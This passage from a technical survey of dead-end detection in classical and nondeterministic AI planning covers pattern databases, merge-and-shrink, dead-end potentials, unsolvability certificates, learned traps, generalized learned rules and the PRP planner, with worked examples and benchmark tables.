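In practice, planners use small values of m. Steinmetz and Hoffmann describe h¹ as reasonably fast, h² as slow and h³ as mostly infeasible when a search computes the heuristic at every state. Computing it only once per problem takes much less time. In Ståhlberg's tests of this approach on 183 problems, h² took less than four seconds per problem and h³ usually less than five minutes. h² proved 23 problems unsolvable, and h³ proved 58. A planner can also use a hand-picked set of conjunctions of different sizes, and CLone adds new ones during the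 search whenever it finds a dead end that its current set fails to detect.

### Pattern databases

A planner can also simplify a problem by leaving out most of its variables. The remaining variables are called a pattern, and the smaller problem is called a projection. The projection drops every precondition and effect that mentions a variable outside the pattern. Since this only removes obstacles, every plan for the original problem is still a plan in the projection. So if a state in the projection can't reach the goal, neither can any full state that agrees with it on the pattern.

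A pattern database traditionally stores the distance to the goal for every state in a projection. Pommerening and Seipp (2016), in *Fast Downward Dead-End Pattern Database*, adapted the idea to dead ends, for which most of those entries are useless. Their planner builds the database for one pattern at a time, smaller patterns first, and keeps only the states that are reachable in the projection and have an infinite distance to the goal. It treats each one as a partial description of a state, such as "the truck is in town 3 with no fuel". It stops after 900 seconds, after collecting 10 million descriptions, when no useful patterns remain, or when a description fits the initial state. In that last case the problem is unsolvable and the planner needs no search.

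Otherwise the planner begins a search and compares each new state with the whole collection. It stores the descriptions in a tree with one variable per level and a "don't care" branch for descriptions that leave the variable out. At each level the planner follows both the branch for the state's value and the "don't care" branch. If it reaches a stored description, it discards the state.

The advantage over h^m is that the planner can combine a few important variables in a pattern without considering every other combination of the same size. Suppose a problem has a thousand facts, five of which describe two matches and three lamps. The pattern with those five facts has only 32 states, and it is enough to prove the problem unsolvable. To find the same dead end, h³ may have to consider about 167 million conjunctions. But the planner must first find the right pattern, and a thousand facts allow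 more than eight trillion patterns of five. In *Fast Detection of Unsolvable Planning Instances Using Local Consistency*, Bäckström, Jonsson and Ståhlberg (2013) searched systematically through patterns of increasing size. They found that this took very little computation for moderate sizes, but the method can miss unsolvable problems that require larger patterns.

Leaving variables out can also hide a dead end. In the match-and-lamp example, a pattern that omits one of the lamps leaves enough matches for the others, and a pattern that omits one of the matches lets the agent reuse that match forever. The dead end appears only in the pattern with every variable, which is the original problem.

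Gnad, Steinmetz and Hoffmann describe a similar case with a truck that lacks the fuel to deliver its packages. If a planner leaves out the packages, nothing remains to deliver and the projection is trivially solvable. Their planner, Django, treats the fuel realistically and keeps the packages, but ignores deletions for them, so a package counts as being everywhere it has ever been. The truck must still make every trip, so Django can detect that it lacks the fuel. The best version of Django proved 124 of the 183 problems unsolvable, compared with 42 for a version that left variables out instead of relaxing them.

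### Merge-and-shrink

A planner can also keep all the variables but stop distinguishing states whose differences don't matter. The merge-and-shrink method starts with a small graph for each variable, showing how actions change its value. A merge step combines two graphs into one covering both variables. A shrink step then treats several states in a graph as one to limit its size. At the end, a single graph covers the whole problem.

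Grouping states preserves every path to the goal, so if the final graph has no such path, neither does the original problem. But careless grouping can create paths that don't exist in the original problem, and the planner then misses dead ends.

In *MS-Unsat and SimulationDominance*, Torralba, Hoffmann and Kissmann (2016) used shrinking rules that avoid this. One rule groups states that allow the same actions with equivalent results. Another merges states connected in a cycle by actions that require and change nothing outside the current graph, since the agent can move freely among those states. The second rule would be wrong for finding the shortest plan, because it ignores the steps needed to move around the cycle, but it does not affect whether a plan exists. If the planner uses only these rules, the final graph has a path to the goal exactly when the original problem has a plan, so no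 search is necessary.

This can save many states in the lamp example. Suppose the planner merges the lamps first. Once two lamps are in the same graph, it does not matter which is lit, so the states "only lamp 1" and "only lamp 2" can become one. With each further lamp, the graph only has to record how many are lit. The matches likewise reduce to a count. For ten matches and eleven lamps, the final graph has 12 × 11 = 132 states, while the only useful pattern has roughly two million.

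When the parts of a problem are not interchangeable, the graphs may keep growing until the planner runs out of memory. The planner can stay within a size limit by grouping states more coarsely, but it may then miss some dead ends.

Soundness can also depend on where the agent starts. Eriksson and colleagues warn that practical versions of merge-and-shrink often assign an infinite distance to states that are unreachable from the initial state, even if the goal can be reached from them. This is harmless in an ordinary search, which never visits those states. But if something outside the model moves an agent into one of them, the detector may wrongly report a dead end.

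### How Aidos won

Most of Aidos's success came from dead-end potentials. *Fast Downward Aidos* (Seipp, Pommerening and colleagues, 2016) describes this method, which assigns a weight to each fact and usually to each pair of facts. A state's potential is the sum of the weights that apply to it. If no action can lower the potential, and the current state has a higher potential than every goal state, the goal is unreachable. These conditions are linear inequalities, so a standard linear-programming solver can look for suitable weights.

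In the match-and-lamp example, a weight of −1 for each unused match and each lit lamp is enough to prove that no plan exists. Lighting a new lamp leaves the potential unchanged because it replaces one −1 with another, and lighting a lamp again raises the potential because it only wastes a match. The initial state has potential −k, but a state with all k+1 lamps lit has at most −(k+1). This is the obvious argument that there are too few matches, expressed as weights. The next table compares what the four methods need to prove it.

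| Matches | Lamps | Conjunctions for h^(k+1) | States in the only useful pattern | States in the final merge-and-shrink graph | Weights for potentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 1,485 | 2,048 | 42 | 11 |
| 10 | 11 | about 1.4 million | about 2.1 million | 132 | 21 |
| 20 | 21 | about 1.4 trillion | about 2.2 trillion | 462 | 41 |

Potentials also work on less obvious problems. Seipp and colleagues describe a puzzle in which three pebbles start in the corner of a chessboard, on fields (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The player may replace a pebble at (x, y) with two new ones at (x+1, y) and (x, y+1), if both fields are empty, and must clear the three corner fields. Give each pebble at (x, y) the weight 1/2^(x+y). Every move replaces one pebble with two that each weigh half as much, so the total weight stays at its initial value of 1 + ½ + ½ = 2. If every field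 outside the corner held a pebble, those pebbles would weigh 2 in total on an infinite board and less on a finite one, so the corner of a finite board can never be cleared. In the competition's pebbling domain, potentials proved all 23 problems unsolvable without any search, while dead-end pattern databases proved six, the same number as a search without any dead-end test.

Sums of this kind don't capture every reason a problem is unsolvable. Potentials with weights for large enough combinations of facts could detect every classical dead end, but the number of combinations would grow exponentially.

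Aidos also used dead-end pattern databases and a method that looks for a resource the agent can't replenish. That method works out the most the agent could do with the resource, then removes the resource from the model and searches for a plan within this limit. Seipp and colleagues used an automatic tuning program to choose the methods, and tested the resulting 23 configurations on 928 problems. Three configurations together solved every problem that any of the 23 could. Aidos 1 begins with one second of potentials and four seconds of pattern databases, because these often settle a problem immediately. It then allows 420 seconds for the resource method, 1,275 for pattern databases and 100 for potentials. Aidos 2 divides the time almost equally, and an algorithm chose Aidos 3's schedule.

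After the competition, Seipp and colleagues reran the planners and their components on the same hardware. The results below are from these runs, with and without a preprocessing step that uses h² to remove irrelevant actions.

| Method | Solved with preprocessing | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| Search with no dead-end test | 174 | 137 |
| Resource detection | 34 | 48 |
| Dead-end pattern databases (300 seconds to build) | 195 | 173 |
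| Dead-end potentials | 234 | 200 |
| Aidos 3 | 251 | 229 |
| Aidos 2 | 261 | 241 |
| Aidos 1 | 263 | 243 |

The domains contained 455 problems, of which 338 appear to have been unsolvable, judging from the numbers Eriksson and colleagues list. Aidos 1 proved roughly three quarters of those 338 unsolvable. Potentials alone came fairly close, but they did poorly in the domains where pattern databases did well. In the fuel domain, for example, potentials solved 5 problems and pattern databases solved 14. Resource detection brought no advantage, because it found a resource in only three domains and pattern databases did at least as well there.

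A search with neither a dead-end test nor preprocessing solved 137 problems, which is a reason for caution about the scores. It proved that no plan exists by visiting every reachable state, without recognizing any dead ends in advance. An agent about to act can't rely on a half-hour search for each possible outcome. It depends on how many individual dead ends a quick test finds, which the competition did not measure.

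### How many dead ends pattern databases find

Ståhlberg estimated this for pattern databases on the benchmark set of 183 unsolvable problems. For each problem, a computer cluster built 20 million random pattern databases of up to 500,000 states each, and Ståhlberg kept the 1,500 with the largest share of dead-end states. He then tested them on up to 20,000 states near the start of the problem. Since the problems were unsolvable, all of these states were dead ends, and a perfect detector would have found every one.

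| Domain | Average share of sampled dead ends found |
|---|---|
| NoMystery (limited fuel) | 91% |
| Bottleneck | 90% |
| Mystery (limited fuel) | 87% |
| Peg solitaire | 83% |
| Rovers (limited energy) | 77% |
| TPP (limited money) | 76% |
| 3SAT (logic formulas) | 28% |
| Sliding tiles | 0% |

Ståhlberg's own method chose its patterns by gradual improvement and took at most 20 minutes per problem. In most domains it found about as many dead ends as the 1,500 databases, which had taken weeks of computing time. He concluded that better ways of choosing patterns would help little, and that further progress would require combining patterns with other techniques.

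The databases were selected for their individual performance, and many of them may find the same dead ends, so a different collection could exceed these percentages. In 3SAT, Ståhlberg's quick method found many more dead ends than the 1,500 databases did. The sample also contains only states near the start, and the results might differ deeper in a problem. Still, the zero for sliding tiles is striking because it comes from 20 million attempts per problem.

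Adding h³ greatly improved Ståhlberg's method. h³ identifies combinations of facts that can never be true together, and a projection that excludes them has fewer false paths to the goal. In one TPP problem, the average share of dead ends in a database rose from 3.6% to 88.4%. The improved method proved 147 of the 183 problems unsolvable, about the same as SymPA's 148 but fewer than the 170 proved by Aidos, which combines methods instead of relying on a single one.

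### Unsolvability certificates

All these methods are sound in theory, but a programming error can still make a planner report a dead end that does not exist. There is no check for a claim that no plan exists that is as easy as checking a plan by carrying it out step by step. The organizers could therefore disqualify a planner for a false "unsolvable" only if they knew that the problem was solvable.

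Eriksson and colleagues proposed that planners should support each such claim with a certificate that a separate program can check. The certificate describes a set of states with three properties:

1. It contains the state in question.
2. It contains no goal state.
3. No action leads out of it.

An agent in such a set can never reach the goal. Conversely, every classical dead end has a certificate, because the states reachable from it form such a set. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert's shorter account, *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, illustrates the idea with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes but can't pull them. Once a box is against an outer wall, the player can only move it along that wall. If the box's target isn't along that wall, the set of all states with the box against it is a certificate.

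The set may be enormous, so the certificate describes it with a decision diagram or a restricted kind of logical formula, for which the three checks take polynomial time. Each dead-end test provides its own set. For delete relaxation, the set contains all states in which the missing facts are false. For h^m, it contains all states in which all the conjunctions that the heuristic found unreachable are false. When a search combines many tests, the certificate consists of every state the planner examined and one set for each dead end it discarded. The checking program verifies that each action in an examined state leads to another examined state or into one of the sets.

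Eriksson and colleagues tried this on 702 unsolvable problems, with 30 minutes for the planner and four hours for the checking program.

| Dead-end test | Proved unsolvable | Certificate produced | Certificate verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| h^max | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 223 | 191 | 155 |

The planner thus completed about a third fewer proofs with h^max, and about a seventh fewer with merge-and-shrink, when it had to produce certificates. The checking program ran out of time or memory on some of the certificates produced, but it found no invalid ones. The software was a first attempt, and Eriksson and colleagues expected optimization to reduce the overhead. A correct proof applies only to the model, so the agent may still have a way out if the model lacks an action that would help.

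### Applying the tests to nondeterministic actions

A FOND planner can apply any of these tests to each possible outcome of an action. In the road example, even delete relaxation identifies M-flat as a dead end, because no action is applicable there, so the planner can reject to-M at A.

None of the tests can detect X, even with a larger m, a better pattern or a more exact graph, because the tests are sound and X has a weak plan. No certificate can contain X either, because any set that contains X and that no action leads out of must also contain M-ok, and therefore G.

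A classical test can detect a dead end long after the action that caused it, as a small change to the match-and-lamp example shows. Suppose there is one lamp and ten matches, and each match may go out before the lamp is lit. Every state in which the lamp is still dark is a FOND dead end, because all the remaining matches may fail. Fairness does not help, since the agent can't keep trying forever. Yet a classical test detects no dead end as long as one match is left. If the agent could have brought a reliable lighter but left it behind for good, leaving it was the option-destroying action, and the test can't detect a dead end until all ten matches have failed.

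## Learning dead ends from failed searches and small problems

Most planners in the 2016 competition built their dead-end tests before the search began and did not change them afterwards. When such a test misses a dead end, the planner searches everything reachable from it, finds no plan, and may do the same at the next dead end of the same kind. It can avoid much of this repetition by using the first failure to improve the test. A planner can also learn rules for recognizing dead ends from small problems and apply them to larger ones in the same domain, though a rule that holds in every small problem may be wrong in a larger one.

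### Learning from an exhausted region

*Towards Clause-Learning State Space Search* (Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2016) improves the critical-path test, which tracks which combinations of facts can be true together. The planner uses a set C that can contain any combinations, instead of considering all combinations up to a fixed size m. At first C contains only single facts, so the test finds the same dead ends as delete relaxation. The planner searches depth-first and adds combinations to C whenever it discovers a dead end that the test missed.

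The planner discovers that a state is a dead end when it has explored everything reachable from that state, apart from states the dead-end test already rejects, without finding the goal. It checks the whole set of reachable states at once because two dead ends may lead to each other. If it marked a state only after marking all its successors, it could mark neither of them.

Steinmetz and Hoffmann illustrate this with a truck that starts in town A with two units of fuel. Package 1 is in town B and must go to C, and package 2 is in C and must go to B. The only roads connect A with B and A with C, and each drive uses one unit. Exchanging the packages takes five drives, so the problem is unsolvable.

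Suppose the planner first sends the truck to B. There the truck can load and unload package 1, or return to A with an empty tank. The test already rejects the states with an empty tank, so the planner has exhausted a region of two states, one with package 1 on the ground at B and one with it in the truck. The test missed both because it considers facts one at a time. The truck can return to A and now has one unit of fuel, so the test treats being at A with one unit of fuel as possible.

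To find the missing combination, the planner works backward from the goal. Package 1 can get to C only if the truck does, and the truck can get there only from A with fuel. The truck can't have two units, since no action adds fuel, so it would have to be at A with exactly one unit. The planner adds this pair of facts to the set C. To arrive at A with one unit, the truck would have to leave B or C with two, which is impossible. The test now rejects both states in the region.

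Back at the start, the planner's other option is to send the truck to C. Using what the planner learned at B, the improved test rejects the resulting state immediately, because taking package 2 to B also requires the truck to be at A with one unit of fuel. The planner therefore doesn't have to search the other half of the problem.

The critical-path test is sound whatever combinations C contains, so this kind of learning cannot make it unsound. A poor choice only wastes time. Steinmetz and Hoffmann also prove that their procedure always finds combinations with which the test rejects the whole exhausted region. The proof uses combinations that are false everywhere in the region and unreachable from every state just outside it. No path from the region can reach such a combination, because the path would have to end inside the region, where the combination is false, or pass through one of the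 outside states, from which the combination is unreachable.

Evaluating the heuristic takes longer as C grows, so the planner also learns simpler conditions that it can check first. It starts with a complete description of a rejected state and removes details as long as the heuristic still gives an infinite value. For the state with package 1 in the truck, this leaves "the truck is at neither A nor C, it does not have two units of fuel, and package 1 is not at C". Every state that meets this condition is a dead end, wherever package 2 is. The idea comes from SixthSense, a method for probabilistic planning. The learned conditions find fewer dead ends than the heuristic does, and the one above doesn't cover states with the truck at C. According to *Critical-Path Dead-End Detection versus NoGoods*, a planner could compute a single formula before the search starts and use it to reject exactly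 the same states as the heuristic, but the formula is too large to be of much practical use.

Steinmetz and Hoffmann tested the method on three domains with a limited resource, with budgets from 0.5 to 1.4 times the minimum needed. Problems with less than the minimum are unsolvable. Each run had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. The last column gives the geometric mean of the factor by which learning reduced the number of states searched, for problems solved both with and without learning.

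| Domain | Problems | Solved without learning | Solved with learning | Solved by the better of two merge-and-shrink planners | Reduction in states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoMystery | 300 | 52 | 184 | 253 | 412 |
| Rovers | 300 | 12 | 208 | 147 | 681 |
| TPP | 50 | 17 | 25 | 31 | 34 |

The planner learns from a region only after searching it, so the reduction comes entirely from recognizing dead ends it had not yet explored. In most other domains, including peg solitaire and sliding tiles, learning often reduced the search substantially but took more time than it saved. Depth-first search suits this kind of learning because it finishes one region before starting another, whereas other search orders often left so many regions unfinished that the planner had little to learn from.

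### Traps

A trap is a set of states that no action leaves. If it contains no goal state, every state in it is a dead end. Eriksson and colleagues' certificates are valid for the same reason. In *Traps, Invariants, and Dead-Ends*, Lipovetzky, Muise and Geffner (2016) look for traps before the search begins. They describe a trap by a list of conditions, each combining at most k facts, and a state belongs to the trap if it meets at least one condition.

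Suppose there are two lamps and one match, and the goal requires lamp 2 to be lit. The condition "no match left and lamp 2 unlit" describes a trap. Lighting a lamp requires a match, so once the condition is true, it stays true and the goal can't be reached. Both parts are necessary. "No match left" also stays true on its own, but it may be true in a goal state. "Lamp 2 unlit" rules out the goal, but it stops being true if someone lights lamp 2 with the match.

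Steinmetz and Hoffmann, in *Search and Learn*, describe how to compute the largest trap of this form:

1. List all combinations of at most k facts.
2. Remove every combination that does not conflict with the goal.
3. Remove a combination if some action could be taken in a state that fits it and none of the remaining combinations is certain to hold afterwards.
4. Repeat step 3 until no more combinations can be removed.

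With k = 1, the procedure removes every condition in the two-lamp problem. With k = 2, three conditions remain: "no match left and lamp 1 unlit", "no match left and lamp 2 unlit", and "both lamps unlit". The last one holds in the initial state. Lighting either lamp uses up the match and leaves the other lamp unlit, so the resulting state satisfies one of the other two conditions. The procedure therefore proves, without any search, that the problem is unsolvable.

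Lipovetzky and colleagues acknowledge that the computation time grows exponentially with k. With ten matches and eleven lamps, every useful condition needs at least eleven facts, because any shorter condition also holds in some state with enough matches for the remaining lamps. There are about 1.3 billion combinations of up to eleven facts. However, the planner does this work only once, while it has to evaluate h¹ or h² at each state.

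In practice, traps for small values of k help little. When Steinmetz and Hoffmann tried the method on 691 unsolvable problems, search solved 182 both without any dead-end test and with traps for k = 1. Traps for k = 2 raised the number to 199. They were most useful in Mystery, where they covered the initial state of all nine problems.

### Learning traps during the search

*Search and Learn* (2017) builds traps from the dead ends that the planner encounters, instead of listing all combinations. When a depth-first search has exhausted a group of states that can all reach one another, the planner looks for a short condition that covers each of them. It starts with one fact that conflicts with the goal, then adds facts until no action leads out of the trap.

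Suppose the planner has used its only match on lamp 1. Lamp 2 is still unlit, which conflicts with the goal, so the planner starts with the condition "lamp 2 unlit". This is not enough, because it also fits states where the planner still has a match and can light lamp 2. Adding "no match left" excludes those states, and the planner can leave out whether lamp 1 is lit. If the model also included a person's position in the house, the condition could leave that out too and would then cover the same dead end in every room. The choice of facts affects how much the condition covers. If the planner had added "lamp 1 lit" before "no match left", the result would have been a complete description of a single state.

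The planner can also combine traps with another dead-end test. An action may then lead out of the trap as long as the other test rejects the resulting state, so the trap doesn't have to cover dead ends that the other test already finds. Experiments on the 691 problems compared several tests with and without learned traps.

| Dead-end test | Solved without learned traps | Solved with learned traps |
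|---|---|---|
| None | 182 | 445 |
| h¹ | 215 | 452 |
| h² | 304 | 403 |
| Dead-end potentials | 304 | 438 |
| Merge-and-shrink with a size limit | 408 | 374 |
| Dead-end pattern databases | 449 | 492 |
| Aidos without two incompatible components | 544 | 586 |

The original Aidos solved 558. Nearly all the improvement comes from 325 problems with a limited resource, where learned traps raised the number solved from 34 to 304 when the planner had no other test. On the 327 problems from the 2016 competition, the number solved fell from 131 to 129, and from 259 to 246 for the modified Aidos. In peg solitaire, the learned conditions did not generalize to other states, so learning only took up time. In a version of the cocktail-mixing domain Barman, the planner often ran out of time while shortening the conditions, and the number of problems solved without another test fell from 12 to none.

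Before adding a condition, the planner uses the model to check that states that satisfy it can't lead out of the trap, except into states that a sound test has already rejected. Learned traps are therefore sound too. But like the improved critical-path test, they detect only classical dead ends, so neither method can reject X in the road example.

The definition of a trap could be adapted to find X. A FOND planner could ignore any action that may lead to a dead end, since no strong cyclic plan uses such an action. It would then look for sets of states in which every remaining action keeps the agent inside. The only action at X is to-M, which may lead to the dead end M-flat, so X alone would form such a set. This would still be sound, because a strong cyclic plan starting inside the set could never leave it. Steps 1 and 2 of the elimination procedure use the same reasoning.

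### Rules for a whole domain

The dead ends a planner learns in a problem with one truck and two packages may be useless in a problem with different towns. In *Learning Generalized Unsolvability Heuristics for Classical Planning* (2021), Ståhlberg, Francès and Seipp looked for rules that apply to every problem in a domain. They generated problems small enough to explore completely, labelled each state as solvable or unsolvable, and searched for a short logical formula that separates the two groups.

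The formulas compare numbers of objects. In the match-and-lamp example, one formula could be "there are more unlit lamps than unused matches". It would be correct for any number of matches and lamps, whereas h^m needs a larger m for each additional match. A program uses the domain's vocabulary to build up to 80,000 descriptions of groups of objects, such as "locations with a hiker". It then turns them into features that check whether a group is empty or larger than another.

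For their training data, Ståhlberg and colleagues kept only those unsolvable states that a single action can reach from a solvable one. An agent has to recognize these states to avoid making the goal unreachable, and they are sometimes easier to describe than dead ends in general.

They compared three learning methods. T-PERFECT finds the simplest set of features that separates all solvable training states from all unsolvable ones, if one exists. T-SAFE takes one unsolvable state at a time and looks for a condition that fits it but no solvable training state. It may miss some dead ends, but it never labels a solvable training state as a dead end. The third method builds a decision tree by repeatedly choosing the feature that best splits the remaining states. This takes seconds instead of minutes or hours, but the tree may both miss dead ends and label solvable states as dead ends.

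The next table gives the results on states from problems not used for learning. Precision is the share of rejected states that are dead ends, so a sound detector has precision 1. Recall is the share of dead ends that the rule rejects, so a complete detector has recall 1. The heuristic h² always has precision 1.

| Domain | h² recall | T-SAFE precision | T-SAFE recall | Decision tree precision | Decision tree recall |
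|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Childsnack | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Hiking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NoMystery | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Spanner | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Woodworking | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

T-PERFECT produced a rule in only three domains: Hiking, Spanner and Woodworking.

The learners have their greatest advantage over the older tests in Spanner. A worker walks down a one-way corridor, picking up spanners that each work only once, and must tighten several nuts at the end. Walking past a needed spanner makes the goal unreachable, although the worker may not run out of spanners until much later. h² detected 13% of these dead ends and h³ detected 31%. All three learners learned the same formula, which rejects a state if the loose nuts and the spanners left behind together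 outnumber the unused spanners. This means the worker has too few usable spanners in hand or ahead to tighten the remaining nuts.

This formula provably describes all the dead ends in Spanner and nothing else, however many nuts and spanners there are, so the learned detector is sound and complete. In Hiking, where walkers need a car to set up their tent at the end of each stage, all three learners again found the same rule, that a state is a dead end if no walker is at a place with a car. This rule is also sound and complete.

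Even a cautious learner can produce a rule that mistakes solvable states for dead ends, unless the rule is proved correct. T-SAFE made no such mistakes in training, but its Woodworking rule rejected roughly ten of the 500 solvable test states. The decision tree for NoMystery rejected about half of the solvable states, perhaps partly because the features ignored facts relating three objects, such as the fuel needed to drive between two places. The Childsnack rule made no errors on the test states, but this doesn't prove it correct. A perfect rule for that domain requires more complex features than the program had generated when it reached its limit.

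The test problems were also about as small as the training problems, because the researchers had to explore them completely to find the correct answers. The precision figures therefore don't show how often the rules fail on large problems.

A planner can reduce the harm from false alarms by postponing states that appear unsolvable instead of discarding them. Musayev's 2025 poster *Combining Policies and Heuristics for Classical Planning* describes a planner that combines a learned policy with a list of states still to be explored. The planner sorts the list first by whether a state appears unsolvable and then by its estimated distance to the goal, so a state that seems solvable at distance 10 comes before one that seems unsolvable at distance 7. A false alarm may delay the search, but it can't remove the only route to the goal. Postponement is less useful to an agent that is about to act,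 because the agent still has to decide whether to accept the risk.

### General policies for FOND problems

Ståhlberg and colleagues count a state as solvable if it has a weak plan, so their rules are not meant to reject states like X. Hofmann and Geffner's 2024 method uses the elimination procedure to find every FOND dead end in the training problems, so its training labels distinguish X from safe states. It then learns a policy for the whole domain, together with conditions that describe the dead ends to avoid.

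The policy consists of rules about features, such as "if the acrobat is on the beam and has no broken leg, reduce the distance to the goal". The dead-end conditions are called constraints. The agent may take an action if at least one of its outcomes matches a rule and none satisfies a constraint, so an action with one promising and one fatal outcome is forbidden.

Hofmann and Geffner prove that a policy of this kind can be built from a general policy for classical problems, as long as the constraints cover every reachable dead end and the policy can always obey them. A classical policy for the whole domain already contains instructions for every solvable state, so if an action has an unexpected outcome, the agent continues from the new state as if it had started there. The policy must still avoid dead ends, which are states from which no policy can guarantee success.

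The learner solves an optimization problem to find the simplest features that distinguish goal states from other states, solvable states from dead ends, and useful transitions from the rest. Every solvable state must also have a useful transition that comes from an action without fatal outcomes. Training begins with the smallest problem. Whenever the current policy fails on the next larger one, the learner adds that problem to the training set and starts again.

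In the acrobatics domain, an acrobat must get to the far end of a beam whose only ladder is at the near end. The acrobat may fall harmlessly when walking but may break a leg when jumping. The learned constraint forbids any action that may leave the acrobat off the beam with a broken leg, which rules out jumping. Under the rules, an acrobat on the ground returns to the ladder and climbs up, and one on the beam moves toward the goal.

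The constraint learned in Doors covers dead ends of the same kind as X. It rejects exactly the states where a player without the key can no longer be sure of winning, so a player following the policy picks up the key before leaving the first room.

A second version of the method uses transition constraints, which describe forbidden changes instead of forbidden states. The table shows the number of problems solved in the eight domains where the policies needed constraints.

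| Domain | Problems | Solved with state constraints | Solved with transition constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobatics | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Doors | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Islands | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Tireworld | 980 | 7 | 980 |
| Triangle-tireworld | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| First-responders | 99 | 15 | 15 |
| Miner | 69 | 13 | 13 |
| Spiky-tireworld | 170 | 36 | 17 |

In four other domains (Beam-walk and three variants of Blocksworld), both versions solved every problem without any constraints. Hofmann and Geffner therefore report success in seven of twelve domains with state constraints and nine with transition constraints. In the eight domains that required learning about dead ends, state constraints succeeded in three and transition constraints in five.

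In Tireworld, the learner found no suitable state constraints with features up to the maximum complexity, but it did find transition constraints after training on four problems with at most five objects each. The resulting policy solved problems with up to 100 objects. Most other failures occurred because the training problems became too large for the optimization program, which ran out of memory or exceeded its limit on the number of facts. In Miner, the program used more than twelve days of processor time with state constraints and 28 with transition constraints, and neither policy solved more than 13 of the 69 problems. When learning succeeds, however, the agent only has to evaluate a handful of features before each action.

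### Proving a learned policy correct

For Acrobatics, Doors, Islands and one variant of Blocksworld, Hofmann and Geffner prove that the policies with state constraints solve every solvable problem in the domain, whatever its size. Their proofs establish three properties:

1. The policy never leads to a dead end.
2. It offers an applicable action in every solvable state.
3. Each of its actions has at least one outcome that reduces some measure of the remaining work.

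Together, these properties ensure the goal always stays reachable, so the policy is a strong cyclic plan. In Acrobatics, the measure has to count being on the ground as more remaining work than being anywhere on the beam. Distance to the goal isn't enough, because an acrobat on the ground has to walk away from the goal to get to the ladder.

Such a proof covers the policy as a whole and doesn't establish that each constraint is a sound detector. A policy can be correct even if its constraints forbid some harmless actions, as long as enough other actions remain.

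The other policies have only passed a simulation test. Hofmann and Geffner ran each policy ten times on every problem, choosing action outcomes at random, and counted the problem as solved if all ten runs reached the goal. A policy that ended in a dead end once in every twenty runs on average would still pass this test about 60% of the time. The successes in Tireworld and Triangle-tireworld rest on this test alone. The constraints in these domains may miss a dead end that never came up in the simulations, and an agent relying on them would discover the dead end only after entering it.

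## PRP and PR2: forbidding actions that may lead to a dead end

A planner with a model can examine every outcome of every action in its policy before anyone acts on it, including rare outcomes that ten simulated runs can miss. The planners PRP (2012) and PR2 (2024) do this while using a classical planner for most of the search. They record the dead ends they find while building a policy, then forbid the actions that may lead there, whereas MBP computes every dead end in the problem.

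### Building a policy from classical plans

The classical planner works with the all-outcomes determinization. In the road example, driving from A to M becomes two actions, one that arrives safely and one that ends with a flat tire, and the planner may use either. It produces a weak plan. The FOND planner then examines the outcomes that this plan did not use. Whenever one of them leads to a state where the policy has no action, the FOND planner calls the classical planner again from that state. It stops when the policy covers every state it can reach.

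Suppose the first plan from A is to-B followed by to-G. The only uncovered outcome is B-flat, and from there the classical planner finds fit-spare followed by to-G. If fit-spare fails, the car is still at B-flat, where the policy already has an action, so two calls to the planner have produced a strong cyclic plan. In a problem without dead ends, the number of calls never exceeds the number of states the policy can reach, according to *Compact Policies for Fully-Observable Non-Deterministic Planning as SAT*.

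NDP introduced this approach in 2008, and FIP followed in 2011. *Improved Non-deterministic Planning by Exploiting State Relevance* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2012) introduced PRP, which needs fewer calls because it leaves irrelevant details out of the policy. After finding a plan, PRP works backward from the goal to determine which facts each action and the rest of the plan depend on. The policy then assigns that action to every state with those facts. If the model also recorded whether the car radio is on, a planner that uses complete states would need one entry for each setting, while PRP would need only one.

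To measure the effect, Muise and colleagues added up to five irrelevant facts to Blocksworld and let every action switch them on or off at random. A version of PRP that used complete states solved 85 of 150 problems, and a version with partial states in its policy solved 130. Neither version could read in the remaining 20, which had too many actions.

Dead ends interrupt this process. If the first plan from A is to-M followed by to-G, the uncovered outcome is M-flat, from which no plan exists. FIP would backtrack and look for another plan, but it might fail to recognize the same dead end later, and it does not look for what makes M-flat a dead end. PRP records the dead end and continues with the other outcomes. At the end of the pass, it works out which actions to forbid, discards the policy and starts again from the initial state.

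### Describing a dead end with fewer facts

PRP looks for a description shorter than a complete state that still guarantees a dead end, since the planner may never meet exactly the same state again. The idea comes from *SixthSense* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2010), which dealt with planning with known outcome probabilities. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld observed that a problem may have millions of dead ends but only a few reasons for them. For example, a Mars rover that has flipped upside down is stuck wherever it is and whichever way its wheels point. They called a short condition that holds only in dead ends a "nogood".

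SixthSense builds a candidate nogood from about 100 successful plans. It first works out which facts each plan needs at the start. A state with all the facts that one plan needs can reach the goal, so a nogood must contradict at least one fact from every plan's set. SixthSense chooses facts that do this, preferring those that are common among the dead ends found so far. Some other plan might still work, so it then tests the candidate. If the candidate leaves a variable open, the test allows all of that variable's values at once, which can only make the goal easier to reach. If the goal is still unreachable, every non-goal state that matches the candidate is a dead end. SixthSense then removes one fact at a time from the candidate and keeps each removal that passes the same test.

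Kolobov and colleagues prove that deciding whether a condition is a nogood is PSPACE-complete, as hard as classical planning. Their test is sound, but because it runs in polynomial time, it rejects some correct nogoods. On the largest competition problems, SixthSense reduced memory use by up to 90% and planning time by 30% or more, and it almost never took more than a tenth of the total time. It worked less well when the same reason for a dead end could involve many different objects. In a blocks domain where blocks can explode, a block is stuck if an exploded block lies anywhere above it. SixthSense cannot refer to "some block", so it would need a separate nogood for each combination of blocks, and each would be too rare to learn.

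PRP skips the proposal stage. It starts with the complete description of a dead end it has found and drops variables as long as the delete-relaxed problem stays unsolvable. In the road example with a radio, M-flat consists of three facts: the car is at M, a tire is flat and the radio is on. The goal is still unreachable without the radio fact, so PRP drops it. Without the tire fact, the car might be able to drive to G, and without the location, it might be at B next to a spare, so PRP keeps both. The result is "at M with a flat tire", which also covers the dead end with the radio off.

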